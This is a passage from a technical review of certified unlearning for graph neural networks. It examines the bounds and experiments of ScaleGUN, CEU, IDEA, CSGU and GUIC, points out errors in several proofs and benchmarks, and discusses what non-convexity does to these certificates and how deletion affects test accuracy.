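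In practice, ScaleGUN uses a data-dependent bound. Let s be the Newton step, $\hat{Z}'$ the approximate embeddings after the deletion, and R the matrix of residues, with one row per node and one column per feature, summed over the levels. Then, according to Yi and Wei,

$$\|\nabla L(w^-; D')\| \le 2c_1\|\mathbf{1}^\top R\| + \gamma_2\,\|\hat{Z}'\|\,\|s\|\,\|\hat{Z}'s\|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}^\top R$ adds up each column of R. The last term is Chien and colleagues' bound for one update. The operator adds this term to a running total after every request, as before.

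The approximation part does not accumulate, because it depends only on how far the current approximate embeddings are from the exact ones. At each check, the operator adds its current value to the running total but does not carry that value over to the next check. On Cora, this part made ScaleGUN's bound slightly larger than Chien and colleagues' for the first few edge or node deletions. After many deletions, the two bounds were about the same because the accumulated update errors had become much larger than the approximation part.

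The derivation of the approximation part contains an error. It sums signed residues, so positive and negative ones cancel. But the training gradient multiplies each node's embedding error by that node's own ℓ′, which can also be positive or negative. Suppose two unconnected training nodes have opposite labels, the weights are zero, and the embedding errors are 0.1 and −0.1. The signed sum is zero, so the formula gives zero for the approximation part. But ℓ′ is −0.5 for one node and 0.5 for the other, so both errors change the gradient in the same direction and the true difference is 0.1, more than four times the budget of 0.023 in Chien and colleagues' default settings.

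A correct version would sum absolute values and add a term for the change in ℓ′, which grows with the length of the weight vector. On ogbn-papers100M, the absolute values alone could contribute up to about 2.5 of the 3.4 available.

The scale of the embeddings is another difficulty. Under the normalisation described earlier, the training data can contribute at most 1 to any entry of the loss gradient, whereas the noise has a standard deviation of 15. The noise would then determine the weights almost entirely, and the classifier could not have reached the 60% accuracy that Yi and Wei report for 172 classes. They must therefore have trained on embeddings of a larger scale, which increases the embedding errors by the same factor. The guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 on this graph needs to be rechecked with absolute values and at the scale used for training.

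A smaller threshold would probably be enough to pass that check. Yi and Wei varied $r_{\max}$ on ogbn-arxiv while deleting 100 random edges one at a time.

| $r_{\max}$ | Accuracy before deletions | Retrainings per 100 requests | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 55.23% | 100 | 3.30 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57.84% | 100 | 3.60 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 57.84% | 85 | 3.31 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84% | 57 | 1.81 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 57.84% | 0 | 0.92 |
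| 10⁻¹⁵ | 57.84% | 0 | 0.93 |

Updating the embeddings took between 0.71 and 0.77 seconds at every threshold, so a finer approximation barely slowed deletion. It lengthens the initial propagation, but the operator runs that only once.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the right threshold. It stopped improving once the threshold was lowered to 10⁻⁷, but the algorithm still needed to retrain until the threshold reached about 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻¹⁰, the update errors from all 100 requests together fit within the budget, so the retraining at 10⁻⁷ must have been due almost entirely to approximation error.

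Retraining does not solve that problem because ScaleGUN reuses its existing approximate embeddings, which leaves the approximation part unchanged. If that part alone exceeds the budget, even a newly retrained model has no certificate relative to exact embeddings. An operator should lower the threshold in that case, but the published algorithm only retrains and continues.

### Where the speed comes from

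On ogbn-papers100M, ScaleGUN deleted 5,000 random edges in 20 seconds, including 5 seconds to update the embeddings. Retraining from scratch took 1.91 hours, about 340 times as long.

That comparison combines two changes, since retraining also included recomputing all the embeddings exactly. An operator could instead update the embeddings with Forward Push and retrain only the classifier. Yi and Wei point out that ScaleGUN itself does this whenever the budget runs out. For the 5,000 edges, updating the embeddings would take about 5 seconds and retraining the classifier at most 80, for a total of at most about 85 seconds. Fast propagation therefore makes retraining about 80 times faster, and the certified update is about four times faster still.

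In the more detailed experiments on the same graph, the certified update contributed even less. The middle column below shows ScaleGUN's propagation time plus the time retraining spent on everything except propagation.

| Deleted in one batch | ScaleGUN (s) | Fast propagation, then retraining (s) | Full retraining (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random edges | 20 | 85 | 6,900 |
| 2,000 edges between low-degree nodes | 55 | 70 | 6,764 |
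| Features of 2,000 nodes | 45 | 55 | 5,400 |
| 2,000 nodes | 60 | 84 | 5,202 |

In the last three experiments, ScaleGUN spent 38 to 46 seconds per batch on work other than propagation, compared with about 15 seconds for the random edges. Some batches in those three experiments may have exhausted the budget and triggered retraining.

ScaleGUN's speed advantage over retraining almost disappears for large batches. Deleting 50,000 nodes at once took ScaleGUN 658 seconds, 622 of them for propagation, and retraining on the same embeddings would have taken roughly 685 seconds. D'Angelo and colleagues, whose largest graph was ogbn-arxiv, found that ScaleGUN scaled poorly when they deleted 5% of the edges.

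Results on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products, separate the effect of faster propagation from the effect of replacing retraining with a certified update. Full retraining took 102 seconds per batch of 1,000 deleted edges. Chien and colleagues' certified update with exact propagation took 88 seconds, and most of the difference came from variation in how long the same propagation took. ScaleGUN took 12 seconds, while fast propagation followed by retraining would have taken about 14.

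For many operators, retraining the classifier on the repaired embeddings therefore seems the better choice. Retraining leaves no update errors to accumulate, so the noise only has to mask the approximation error. It also uses fresh noise for every release, so an observer can't cancel the noise by comparing successive models. The certified update makes more sense when requests arrive one at a time and an extra minute of delay matters.

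Either approach requires the operator to store reserves and residues for every node, feature and level, which takes roughly 300 gigabytes in single precision for ogbn-papers100M. Yi and Wei used a machine with about a terabyte of memory.

### Accuracy on the largest graph

Random deletions barely affect accuracy on a graph this size, so Yi and Wei chose edges whose removal was more likely to lower it. They took test papers with few links and deleted their links to papers in the same subject area. After 10,000 such deletions, ScaleGUN's accuracy had fallen from 59.8% to 59.2%, and the retrained model's from 60.0% to 59.3%. After 10,000 nodes were deleted, ScaleGUN scored 59.6% and the retrained model 60.0%. The differences between the two models are small, but the deletions also had little effect on accuracy, so a model left unchanged might have scored about the same.

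Yi and Wei ran a more informative test with planted data. They gave a group of training nodes 100 extra features and a false label that no other node had, then deleted the group. On ogbn-products, with 50,000 planted nodes, the original model assigned the false label to 46% of all nodes in the graph. After the deletion, neither ScaleGUN nor the retrained model assigned it to any node. This shows that the update removes a strong and obvious influence, but not that it removes everything the certificate covers.

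The fast embeddings also work with more accurate classifiers. When Yi and Wei replaced the linear classifier on ogbn-papers100M with a two-layer neural network, accuracy rose to about 63%, and deleting a batch of 2,000 edges took 10 seconds, excluding propagation. But the network's loss is not convex, so these updates have no certificate.

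## Certificates for nonlinear graph networks

Every certificate described so far applies to a linear classifier on embeddings computed without learned weights. The most widely used GNNs, such as the graph convolutional network (GCN), the graph attention network (GAT) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), learn weights in every layer and apply a nonlinear function between layers. Several methods offer certified deletion for such networks, but most of their proofs assume that the loss is convex, which is not true for these networks.

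### What fails without convexity

A deep network's loss is not convex because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and predicts the product ab for everyone. Suppose two people report the values 1 and −0.78. Training minimises the average of ½(ab − y)², where y is the reported value, plus a penalty of 0.05(a² + b²). The person who reported −0.78 then asks for their data to be deleted.

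| | Weights a and b | Prediction | Gradient for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | both 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.089 |
| After the Newton update | both −0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.002 |
| Retrained model | both 0.949 or both −0.949 | 0.9 | 0 |

The remaining data have two best solutions, which make the same prediction but lie 2.7 apart. Retraining reaches one or the other depending on its random starting point, so there is no unique set of retrained weights to measure the distance to. Larger networks have far more of these duplicates. In a layer of 32 hidden units, swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the predictions, so each solution can have up to 32! (about 10³⁵) equivalent copies.

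The Newton update also moves the weights in the wrong direction. It steps toward a point where the gradient is zero, whether or not that point is a minimum. Here the loss has negative curvature (−0.87) in the direction in which both weights grow together, and the update moves the weights toward a saddle point at a = b = 0. It removes 98% of the gradient but moves the prediction further from 0.9.

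A small gradient residual therefore no longer supports a certificate. The proof for SGC relied on a one-to-one match between noise vectors and trained weights, but in this example the gradient is exactly zero at three pairs of weights, the two minima and the saddle point. An update could land on the saddle point with zero residual, and an observer could still distinguish the result from a retrained model, because retraining almost never ends there.

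The update is undefined for some networks. Many GNNs use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the output unchanged. Without a penalty on the weights, the loss is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse at a minimum.

A stronger penalty removes the flat direction but cannot make the loss convex everywhere. In the example, with weights a and −a and penalty strength λ (0.1 above), the curvature in the same direction is λ − 1 − a², which is negative for any λ once a is large enough.

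### CEU and the deletion of edges

*Certified Edge Unlearning for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced CEU, which deletes a batch of edges with one update. An operator can run the update on any GNN, but the certificate requires a strictly convex loss. Wu and colleagues state this as their first assumption and say that the deep networks in their experiments do not meet it, so the certificate does not cover those networks. Later papers nevertheless disagree about whether CEU covers nonlinear GNNs. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, treat its bounds as valid across different GNNs, while D'Angelo and colleagues say that it does not cover nonlinear ones.

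In a network with K layers, deleting an edge can change the representations of both endpoints and of every node within K edges of them. Call this set A. With n nodes in the training graph, CEU computes

$$w^- = w^* + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \sum_{v\in A}\big[\nabla \ell_v(w^*; E) - \nabla \ell_v(w^*; E')\big],$$

where $\ell_v$ is the loss at node v, E and E′ are the edges before and after the deletion, and H is the average Hessian. This is nearly the Newton update used for SGC. The sum leaves out nodes outside A because their two gradients would cancel. CEU also uses the same loss perturbation to hide the residual.

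Deep networks have too many weights for an operator to store the Hessian. For a GCN trained on CS, a graph of 18,333 researchers linked by co-authorship, the Hessian would take up about 50 gigabytes. CEU therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which computes $H^{-1}\Delta$ from repeated products of the Hessian with a vector and uses memory proportional only to the number of weights.

If the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, CEU adds the regularisation strength λ to all of them. The experiments set λ to 0.01, which would change the curvature of −0.87 in the two-weight example to −0.86. Damping of this size helps only when the negative curvature is very slight. It also changes the equation the step solves, which leaves an extra residual of λ times the length of the step.

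For convex losses, the data-dependent bound on the residual of the average loss is

$$\frac{\gamma}{n^2}\,\|H^{-1}\Delta\|^2,$$

where γ limits how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move. The remaining assumptions, on gradients and features, are much like those for SGC.

Even for linear models, this proof has a gap. CEU computes H on the original graph, but the proof treats it as the Hessian on the reduced graph. With squared loss, γ is zero, so the bound on the residual is also zero, but the actual residual can be larger. When the three linked people from the first section lose the edge between nodes 1 and 2, their embeddings change from 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.75, 0.45 and 0.6. The sum of squares, which is the unpenalised Hessian for squared loss, rises from 1.08 to 1.125. A step based on the old Hessian therefore leaves a residual of about 4% of Δ. An operator can fix this by computing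 the Hessian on the reduced graph, as Chien and colleagues do. A strict bound would also have to include the error from stopping the conjugate gradient method early.

The worst-case bound has a factor of 1/λ⁴, and its proof covers only one round of adding up neighbours' features. For an edge between two nodes with four neighbours each, in a graph with 1,000 nodes and λ = 0.01, the printed formula gives 100,000 (with the usual constants for logistic loss). The proof drops a division by n, and restoring it would reduce the bound to about 100, which is still far too large to be useful. Wu and colleagues tested both bounds on a one-layer linear model by deleting 200 to 1,000 edges from Cora and Citeseer. The worst-case bound was in the hundreds of millions, while the data-dependent bound stayed close to the true residual.

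One of Wu and colleagues' results for linear models conflicts with the theory. The noise should shrink as ε grows, but when they raised ε from 0.1 to 10 on CS, accuracy fell from about 92.5% to 90%, which they attribute to added noise. Either they scaled the noise in the wrong direction or the ε labels are reversed, so these figures cannot show how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

On deep networks, CEU is best judged as an uncertified approximation, and it performed well as one. Wu and colleagues tested GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE (another common GNN) with two to four layers. When they deleted up to 10,000 edges from CS, about 6% of the total, GCN's accuracy stayed within about 1.4 percentage points of a retrained model's, and the update ran up to 5.2 times faster than retraining.

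A link inference attack on the deleted edges had an AUC, the probability of ranking a true edge above a false one, of about 0.96 for the original GCN, 0.55 after CEU and 0.55 after retraining. These results are encouraging but cover only one attack, whereas a certificate would cover every possible attack. The tests also lack a control that deletes the edges from the graph but keeps the old weights. Because a GNN uses the graph when it makes predictions, some of the fall in AUC may have come from the smaller graph alone.

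### IDEA and noise on the weights

Dong and colleagues designed IDEA to handle every kind of unlearning request on any GNN. It can delete nodes, edges and complete feature vectors, as well as individual features, for example when a person withdraws their age but wants the platform to keep using their interests.

For each kind of request, IDEA identifies the training nodes within K edges of the deleted data. It adds up the losses of these nodes on the reduced graph ($L_{\text{add}}$) and on the original graph ($L_{\text{sub}}$, which also includes any deleted nodes). With m training nodes, the update is

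$$w^- = w^* - \frac{1}{m}H^{-1}\big(\nabla L_{\text{add}} - \nabla L_{\text{sub}}\big).$$

This is the same kind of step as CEU's, and it also uses the Hessian from the original graph. If requests of different kinds affect the same nodes, the operator splits them into groups that don't overlap and processes the groups one at a time.

IDEA differs from CEU mainly in its certificate. It leaves the training loss unchanged and adds Gaussian noise to the updated weights. Its proof therefore bounds the distance between weights instead of the gradient residual.

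**The distance bound.** The proof first bounds D, the distance between the original and retrained weights. It assumes that the average loss is strongly convex with constant λ, that each node's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that no node's loss exceeds C at either set of weights. On the reduced graph, the retrained weights are at least as good as the original ones. They can be worse on the original graph only because of the deleted nodes and the remaining nodes whose losses changed. Let $n_d$ and $n_a$ be the numbers of deleted and affected nodes. For a loss that is never negative, the retrained weights' total disadvantage on the original graph is at most

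$$2C n_a + L n_d D.$$

Strong convexity makes this disadvantage at least $m\lambda D^2/2$. Combining the two limits and solving for D gives

$$D \le \frac{L n_d + \sqrt{4m\lambda C n_a + L^2 n_d^2}}{m\lambda}.$$

The published proof allows for negative losses, which doubles the contribution of each affected node, so its last line should have an 8 under the square root instead of the printed 4. The printed formula is correct for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because cross-entropy is never negative.

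The operator adds the length of the update, $\|w^- - w^*\|$, to this limit. The total, ζ, bounds the distance between the updated and retrained weights. Noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\zeta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

on every weight then hides that distance. For the guarantee to hold, the retrained model in the comparison must carry the same noise.

**A worked noise level.** Suppose there are 1,000 training nodes, λ = 0.01, L = C = 1, one deleted node and 20 affected nodes. Leaving out the length of the update,

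$$\zeta = \frac{1 + \sqrt{800 + 1}}{10} \approx 2.9.$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, each weight needs noise with a standard deviation of about 12.7. (With an 8 under the root, ζ would be 4.1 and the standard deviation 17.8.) A two-layer GCN for Cora with 32 hidden units has about 46,000 weights, so hiding a distance of 2.9 would require a noise vector with a length of about 2,700. Individual weights in such a network are usually well below 1, so the noise would determine its predictions.

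This worst-case bound is still much smaller than Chien and colleagues' bound for SGC, which under similar conditions allows the weights to be about 55,000 apart after deleting a node with four neighbours. IDEA's bound is smaller because its derivation limits how much a node's loss can change, without tracking how far the embeddings move. But the bound is inversely proportional only to the square root of the number of training nodes, so the example would need about 1.5 billion of them to bring the noise down to 0.01 per weight.

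The certificate also cannot account for any progress the update makes toward the retrained model, though the update may well make some. ζ is the distance from the retrained weights to the original weights plus the distance from the original weights to the updated ones. An operator who skipped the update could drop the second distance and certify the original model with slightly less noise.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues added noise with standard deviations between 0.001 and 1. They set the constants to typical values from the literature (λ = 0.05, L = 0.25 and C = 3) instead of deriving them from the networks. With these values, deleting one node from Cora with 20 affected neighbours would require noise of about 6.1 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. With noise of 1, the most they used, the true δ would be about 0.28. Their main accuracy test deleted 5% of the nodes at once. If that affected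 1,000 of the remaining training nodes, the required noise would be about 44. The reported scores, such as an F1 score of 72.1 for a GCN on Cora against 76.9 with retraining, are therefore for a model without a meaningful certificate.

**How tight the bound is.** Dong and colleagues deleted 1% to 10% of the edges from Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and compared IDEA's bound with CEU's two bounds and with the measured distance. IDEA's bound was the smallest of the three in every case, by a wider margin for large deletions.

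That comparison has two weaknesses. First, CEU bounds a gradient, so Dong and colleagues had to convert its bounds into distances, and they justified the conversion by assuming that the loss is Lipschitz continuous. This assumption limits how much the loss can change over a given distance, but it doesn't imply that weights with a small gradient are close to the optimum, which requires strong convexity. Second, they measured the distance to the original model after further training on the reduced data, rather than to a model retrained from scratch. They did this to avoid differences due to random starting points, but it keeps the "retrained" weights near the original ones. In the two-weight example, continued training would always reach the nearer solution, while training from scratch would end at the other one about half the time.

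The main obstacle to certifying unlearning in nonlinear graph networks is the requirement of strong convexity. Dong and colleagues present IDEA as independent of any particular GNN or training objective. This is true of its update, but its certificate needs a strongly convex loss, which GCN, GAT and GIN do not have. Of the four models in the experiments, only SGC can meet this assumption, and only with a suitable penalty on the weights.

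### Nonlinear features under a linear classifier

An operator can keep a genuine certificate by confining the nonlinearity to features that do not depend on the deleted data. The classifier on top remains linear, so its loss is still convex. Pan and colleagues do this for graph classification, using a fixed transform called the graph scattering transform.

The transform starts from one number per node and applies several wavelets, filters that pick out variation at different scales on the graph. It takes the absolute value of every result, applies the same wavelets again, and then averages each version over all nodes. With three wavelets and three layers (counting the unfiltered input as the first), a graph of any size becomes a list of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 numbers. The absolute value makes the features nonlinear, but training sets only the weights of the linear classifier.

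The certificate needs the same conditions on the loss as SGC, and wavelets that do not amplify their input too much. For n training graphs and L layers of wavelets that preserve the input's total energy, the residual after deleting a node is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma_2 c^2 L^{3/2}}{\lambda^2 n}.$$

With 1,000 training graphs, three layers and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 52, or about 156 if c accounts for embeddings longer than 1. The comparable bound for deleting a person with four neighbours in SGC was 553,000. The new bound is smaller mostly because a deletion in this task changes only one embedding. It is still thousands of times larger than the residual budget of 0.023, so Pan and colleagues also use a data-dependent bound to decide when to retrain.

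Deleting only a node's features can be easier. The transform averages over all nodes, so one node's features have little influence on the embedding of a large graph. At these settings, the worst-case bound starts to fall as the graph grows beyond about 1,470 nodes.

Across five datasets, the transform was on average 3.5 percentage points more accurate with its nonlinearity, the absolute values, than without it. When Pan and colleagues trained on only 10% of the graphs, the transform also performed about as well as a fully trained GIN. On IMDB, a collection of actors' collaboration networks, it scored 68.6% and GIN scored 66.6%. This comparison probably favours the fixed transform, because GIN had few examples from which to learn better features.

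Pan and colleagues also consider replacing the transform with a GNN trained under differential privacy. The ε values of the GNN and the linear classifier then add. If the private GNN has ε = 5 and the classifier has ε = 1, the combined model has ε = 6, which allows a factor of about 400 between the two probabilities. They conclude that private GNNs may offer no advantage here because such networks have needed a high ε.

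The same design would work for node classification. An operator could train the inner layers of a GNN on a public graph, freeze them, and scale the resulting embeddings to a length of at most 1. Chien and colleagues' data-dependent bound holds for any such embeddings, however nonlinear, as long as the operator recomputes them after each deletion. The same caveats about noise would apply as for SGC. The certificate would fail if the operator had trained the inner layers on the private graph without differential privacy, because updating the last layer would not remove the deleted person's influence from them.

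### Signed graphs

*Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* presents CSGU, a method for unlearning edges, nodes or features in GNNs designed for graphs with positive and negative edges. An edge's sign might show whether one trader trusts another, and the usual task is to predict the sign.

CSGU starts with the deleted edges and repeatedly adds any edge that forms a triangle with one already in the set. It then weights each edge using two theories from sociology. In balance theory, a friend of a friend tends to be a friend, and in status theory, a positive edge is a sign of higher standing. CSGU includes these weights in an influence-function update, which uses the Hessian to estimate how the deletion would change the trained model. It then adds Gaussian noise to the result.

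The certificate assumes that the loss is strongly convex near the trained weights, with λ = 0.0001. This assumption helps only if retraining is certain to reach the same neighbourhood. In the two-weight example, the loss is strongly convex near each of the two solutions, but retraining can end at the distant one. The paper acknowledges that signed GNNs are non-convex and advises careful tuning.

Other parts of the argument would fail even with a convex loss:

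- The proof assumes that edges outside the triangle-based set are unaffected. Suppose three people form a line, A–B–C. Deleting A–B changes B's representation and therefore the prediction for B–C, but the set omits B–C because there is no triangle.
- The noise depends on the largest effect of any single deleted edge. If an operator deletes 500 edges whose effects point the same way, the combined effect can be up to 500 times as large.
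- The noise does not account for the distance between the updated and retrained weights, which is what a certificate has to hide.
- The printed update has the opposite sign to a Newton step, so taken literally it moves the weights away from the retrained solution. This may be a misprint.

The experiments measured privacy with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker guesses whether data was in the training set, and treated a lower AUC as better. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a trust network of Bitcoin traders, the AUC after deleting 2.5% of the edges was 32.7% for CSGU and 55.7% for retraining. The proper target is the retrained model's AUC, which CSGU missed by 23 points. Its lower AUC is not a sign of good privacy, because an attacker could reverse every guess and reach 67.3%. CSGU came closer to retraining on accuracy, with an F1 score of 66.9% against 67.7%.

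### Fairness after a deletion

Deletion can also change how a model treats the people who remain. In *GUIC*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2026) study individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. In their example, three similar loan applicants are all offered an interest rate of 7% because the training objective penalises differences between each pair's rates. When one applicant asks for deletion, two of the three penalties are removed, and the other two applicants' rates move to 6% and 8%.

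Wang and colleagues measure this effect by adding up the squared differences between similar people's predictions, once before the deletion and once after, and comparing the two totals. They say the measure rises when predictions diverge, but the printed formula subtracts the later total from the earlier one, so in the loan example it would give −8 instead of 8.

GUIC's bound on this bias applies to a linear classifier on SGC's embeddings, so GUIC is closer to the methods for SGC than to a certificate for nonlinear networks. The bound assumes that the loss has bounded derivatives, and it grows with the largest number of people similar to any one person.

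GUIC replaces the deleted person with a proxy node to preserve predictions for the remaining nodes. To create the proxy's features, it takes the person's feature vector, removes the direction that most affects the loss, and adds a little noise. It then adjusts the model's weights in a single step and adds Gaussian noise to them to obtain the certificate.

The proxy is hard to reconcile with deletion. On Cora, a graph with 1,433 features, it would keep all but one of the independent directions in the person's data almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that the noise in the proxy prevents reconstruction, but they also keep that noise small so that the proxy stays close to the original. A model retrained without the person would contain no proxy, so to certify closeness to that model, the noise on the weights would also have to hide the proxy's influence. An operator who wants to preserve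 fairness could instead build the proxy from the remaining people's data.

### Certificates without convexity

Some certificates need no assumption about the shape of the loss. The simplest limits the length of the weight vector. If the operator shrinks any weight vector longer than R to length R, the original and retrained weights can be at most 2R apart, whatever the network or deletion request. Adding enough Gaussian noise to both sets of weights makes them hard to tell apart. The operator can then fine-tune the noisy model on the remaining data without weakening the guarantee, because fine-tuning never uses the deleted data. The guarantee compares the resulting model with a retrained model that has gone through the same steps.

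One advantage of this approach for graphs is that its proof doesn't involve embeddings or degrees, so deleting a hub takes no more noise than deleting a node with one neighbor. The operator only has to make sure fine-tuning uses the reduced graph throughout.

With R = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise added to each weight needs a standard deviation of about 8.7. For the GCN with 46,000 weights, the noise vector would be almost 1,900 times as long as the weight vector, so fine-tuning would amount to training from a random start and would save little or no work over full retraining.

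Noisy fine-tuning spreads the noise over many steps. In each step, the operator updates the weights on the remaining data, shrinks them to length R if they are longer, and adds fresh noise. Every step makes the original and retrained models harder to tell apart. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation R, then by a standard argument each step multiplies the largest possible difference in probability between the two models by at most 0.68. After 25 steps the difference is below 0.0001, which meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001.

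That is still a lot of noise, since R limits the length of the whole weight vector. Under the same argument, reducing the noise to R/4 raises the number of steps from 25 to about 146,000, far more than training a GCN normally takes. A sharper analysis could reduce that number, for instance by limiting how far each gradient step can move the weights. Such a method would be worthwhile only if it could certify a network in fewer steps than retraining takes, with noise small enough for the network to keep what it learned.

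## Test accuracy after a certified deletion

A certificate limits how far an updated model can differ from a retrained one, but not how often either model is wrong about nodes outside its training data. Performance on those nodes, called generalisation, depends mostly on choices the operator makes before any deletion request arrives.

### Splitting the test error

Write Err(w) for the share of unseen nodes that the weights w misclassify. The updated model's error is then

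$$\mathrm{Err}(w^-) = \mathrm{Err}(w_r) + \big[\mathrm{Err}(w^-) - \mathrm{Err}(w_r)\big].$$

Only the gap between the updated and retrained models has a bound. The retrained model's error depends on the features, the labels and the type of model, so a certificate can be valid even if the model predicts no better than chance.

The (ε,δ) definition only loosely limits the gap in test accuracy between the updated and retrained models. The weights that misclassify a given unseen node form a set S, so the two inequalities apply to that set. Averaged over all unseen nodes, the updated model's expected error is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the retrained model's, plus δ. At ε = 1, if the retrained model's expected error is 10%, the updated model's could be as high as 27.2% plus δ.

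The gradient residual gives a much tighter limit. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training nodes left after the deletion, the loss has curvature of at least 10 in every direction. If the residual is within the default budget of 0.023, the updated weights are therefore at most 0.0023 from those that retraining with the same noise vector would give. Embeddings have length at most 1, so no node's score differs from the retrained model's by more than 0.0023, and no predicted probability by more than 0.0006. A yes-or-no prediction can differ only if the retrained model's probability is within 0.0006 of 0.5.

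The noise in the training loss affects both models, so the error it causes is part of Err($w_r$). *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* builds this into the definition by using as its reference a retrained model on which the operator has also run the unlearning algorithm with an empty request. With α = 0.1 and Cora's 1,433 features, the noise vector has a length of about 3.8. It can move the weights by about 0.38, over 160 times as far as the residual can. But that movement is spread over 1,433 directions, so the score of any given node typically changes by 0.01 or less. At these settings, neither the noise nor the residual should reduce accuracy much, which fits the 0.1% loss that Chien and colleagues measured on Cora.

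### The price of a linear model

A larger loss can come from having to use SGC at all. D'Angelo and colleagues trained both a GCN and an SGC on five graphs, with these test accuracies before any deletion:

| Graph | GCN | SGC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (Amazon products) | 90.8% | 87.3% | 3.5 |
| Computers (Amazon products) | 79.9% | 75.8% | 4.1 |
| DBLP (citations) | 82.5% | 71.0% | 11.5 |
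| Flickr (social network) | 49.0% | 47.8% | 1.2 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 53.1% | 30.6% | 22.5 |

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee applies only to a weaker model. That model is plausibly weaker, but the size of the gap on ogbn-arxiv is probably due more to training than to linearity. The researchers trained each model for at most 100 passes over the data and stopped early if 10 passes brought too little improvement. Both models were much less accurate than others' models on this graph. Gaur and Sharma cite 71.7% for a plain GCN on the public leaderboard, and Yi and Wei's linear classifier reached 57.8% even with noise in its loss.

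A gap of around 14 points would still be a serious loss of accuracy. But in another benchmark, *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?* (Jain, Kalvani and colleagues, 2026), a more elaborate linear GNN matched a GCN on ogbn-arxiv at 61% and beat it on two other graphs, by 4 and 9 points. The accuracy lost by using a linear model therefore depends heavily on the features, the propagation and the effort spent on training each model.

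### An update that beats its reference

D'Angelo and colleagues then deleted 5% of the edges and compared three certified methods with a retrained SGC. Chien and colleagues' method is called CGU in the benchmarks.

| Graph | Retrained SGC | CGU | ScaleGUN | CEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 85.7% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Computers | 73.0% | 86.3% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| DBLP | 70.5% | 75.6% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
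| Flickr | 44.9% | 5.3% | 48.8% | 47.8% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 26.6% | 37.4% | 36.3% | 30.7% |

CGU is more accurate than the retrained model it is meant to approximate on four of the five graphs, with a gap of 13 points on Computers. A small Newton step cannot produce a gain that large. Removing edges cannot explain it either, because the SGC trained on all the edges also scored well below CGU.

The likely explanation is that the two models come from different training pipelines. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their reference models with the short schedule described above, but ran the graph-specific methods with the settings from those methods' original papers. Chien and colleagues train a separate logistic classifier for each class, with a different optimiser and plain averaging. Testing the certificate requires the accuracy that CGU's own training procedure would reach on the reduced graph,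 and the 85.7% on Photos is therefore not the right figure. CGU's 92.4% is also above the GCN's 90.8%, which is another reason to doubt that linearity lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on this graph.

The 5.3% on Flickr must have some other cause. Flickr has seven classes, so random guessing would score about 14%. If the retrained model scored 44.9%, a certificate with ε = 1 for the whole model would keep the expected accuracy at or above 16.5%. Either the certificate did not hold at these settings or the reference is again the wrong one, and the benchmark cannot show which.

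CEU's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original SGC's on all five graphs, whereas retraining lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 4 points. CEU's update therefore probably changed the weights very little.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten an edge. When D'Angelo and colleagues retrained a GCN on DBLP without half of the edges, accuracy went from 82.5% to 82.3%. A method can also score well without changing the weights. They tested Unlink to Unlearn, which only removes the edges from the graph at prediction time, and it scored 91.0% on Photos after the 5% deletion, against 90.3% for retraining.

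### Agreement on individual nodes

Two models can have the same accuracy but misclassify different nodes. Jain and colleagues therefore measured fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the updated and retrained models predict the same label. They also measured the distance between the two models' class scores (logits) and between their weights. In their main experiments, they deleted a random 10% of a GCN's training nodes and repeated each test five times.

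Their definition of deletion is narrower than the one used for certified methods. A deleted node leaves the training set, but its features and edges stay in the graph, and the retrained model still averages its features into its neighbours' embeddings. For SGC this would make the neighbourhood term zero, so a benchmark built this way omits the changes to neighbours' embeddings that make deletion from a graph difficult.

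IDEA is the only method in the main tests with a claim to (ε,δ) certification, but its certificate doesn't cover a GCN.

| Graph | Retrained accuracy | IDEA accuracy | Fidelity | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 87% | 92% | 18.0 |
| Citeseer | 73% | 77% | 83% | 10.1 |
| Photo | 93% | 93% | 95% | 22.8 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 43% | 41% | 82% | 4.7 |
| Roman-Empire | 41% | 48% | 53% | 22.6 |
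| ogbn-arxiv | 60% | 56% | 76% | 45.8 |

On Roman-Empire, a graph of words linked by syntax, IDEA's accuracy is 7 points higher than the retrained model's, but the two models agree on barely half of the nodes. Accuracy alone would make this look like a success. The retrained model is also a weak reference here, since a tuned GCN reached 91% on the same graph in Gaur and Sharma's tests. On Citeseer, retraining after the deletion lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, but IDEA stayed at 77%.

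The logit distances must be between raw class scores. Jain and colleagues describe them as distances between probability distributions, but two such distributions are never more than √2 apart. GIF, an uncertified method with a very similar update, had distances of 3.6 on Cora and 5.0 on ogbn-arxiv. IDEA's distances are several times as large, plausibly because it adds Gaussian noise to the weights.

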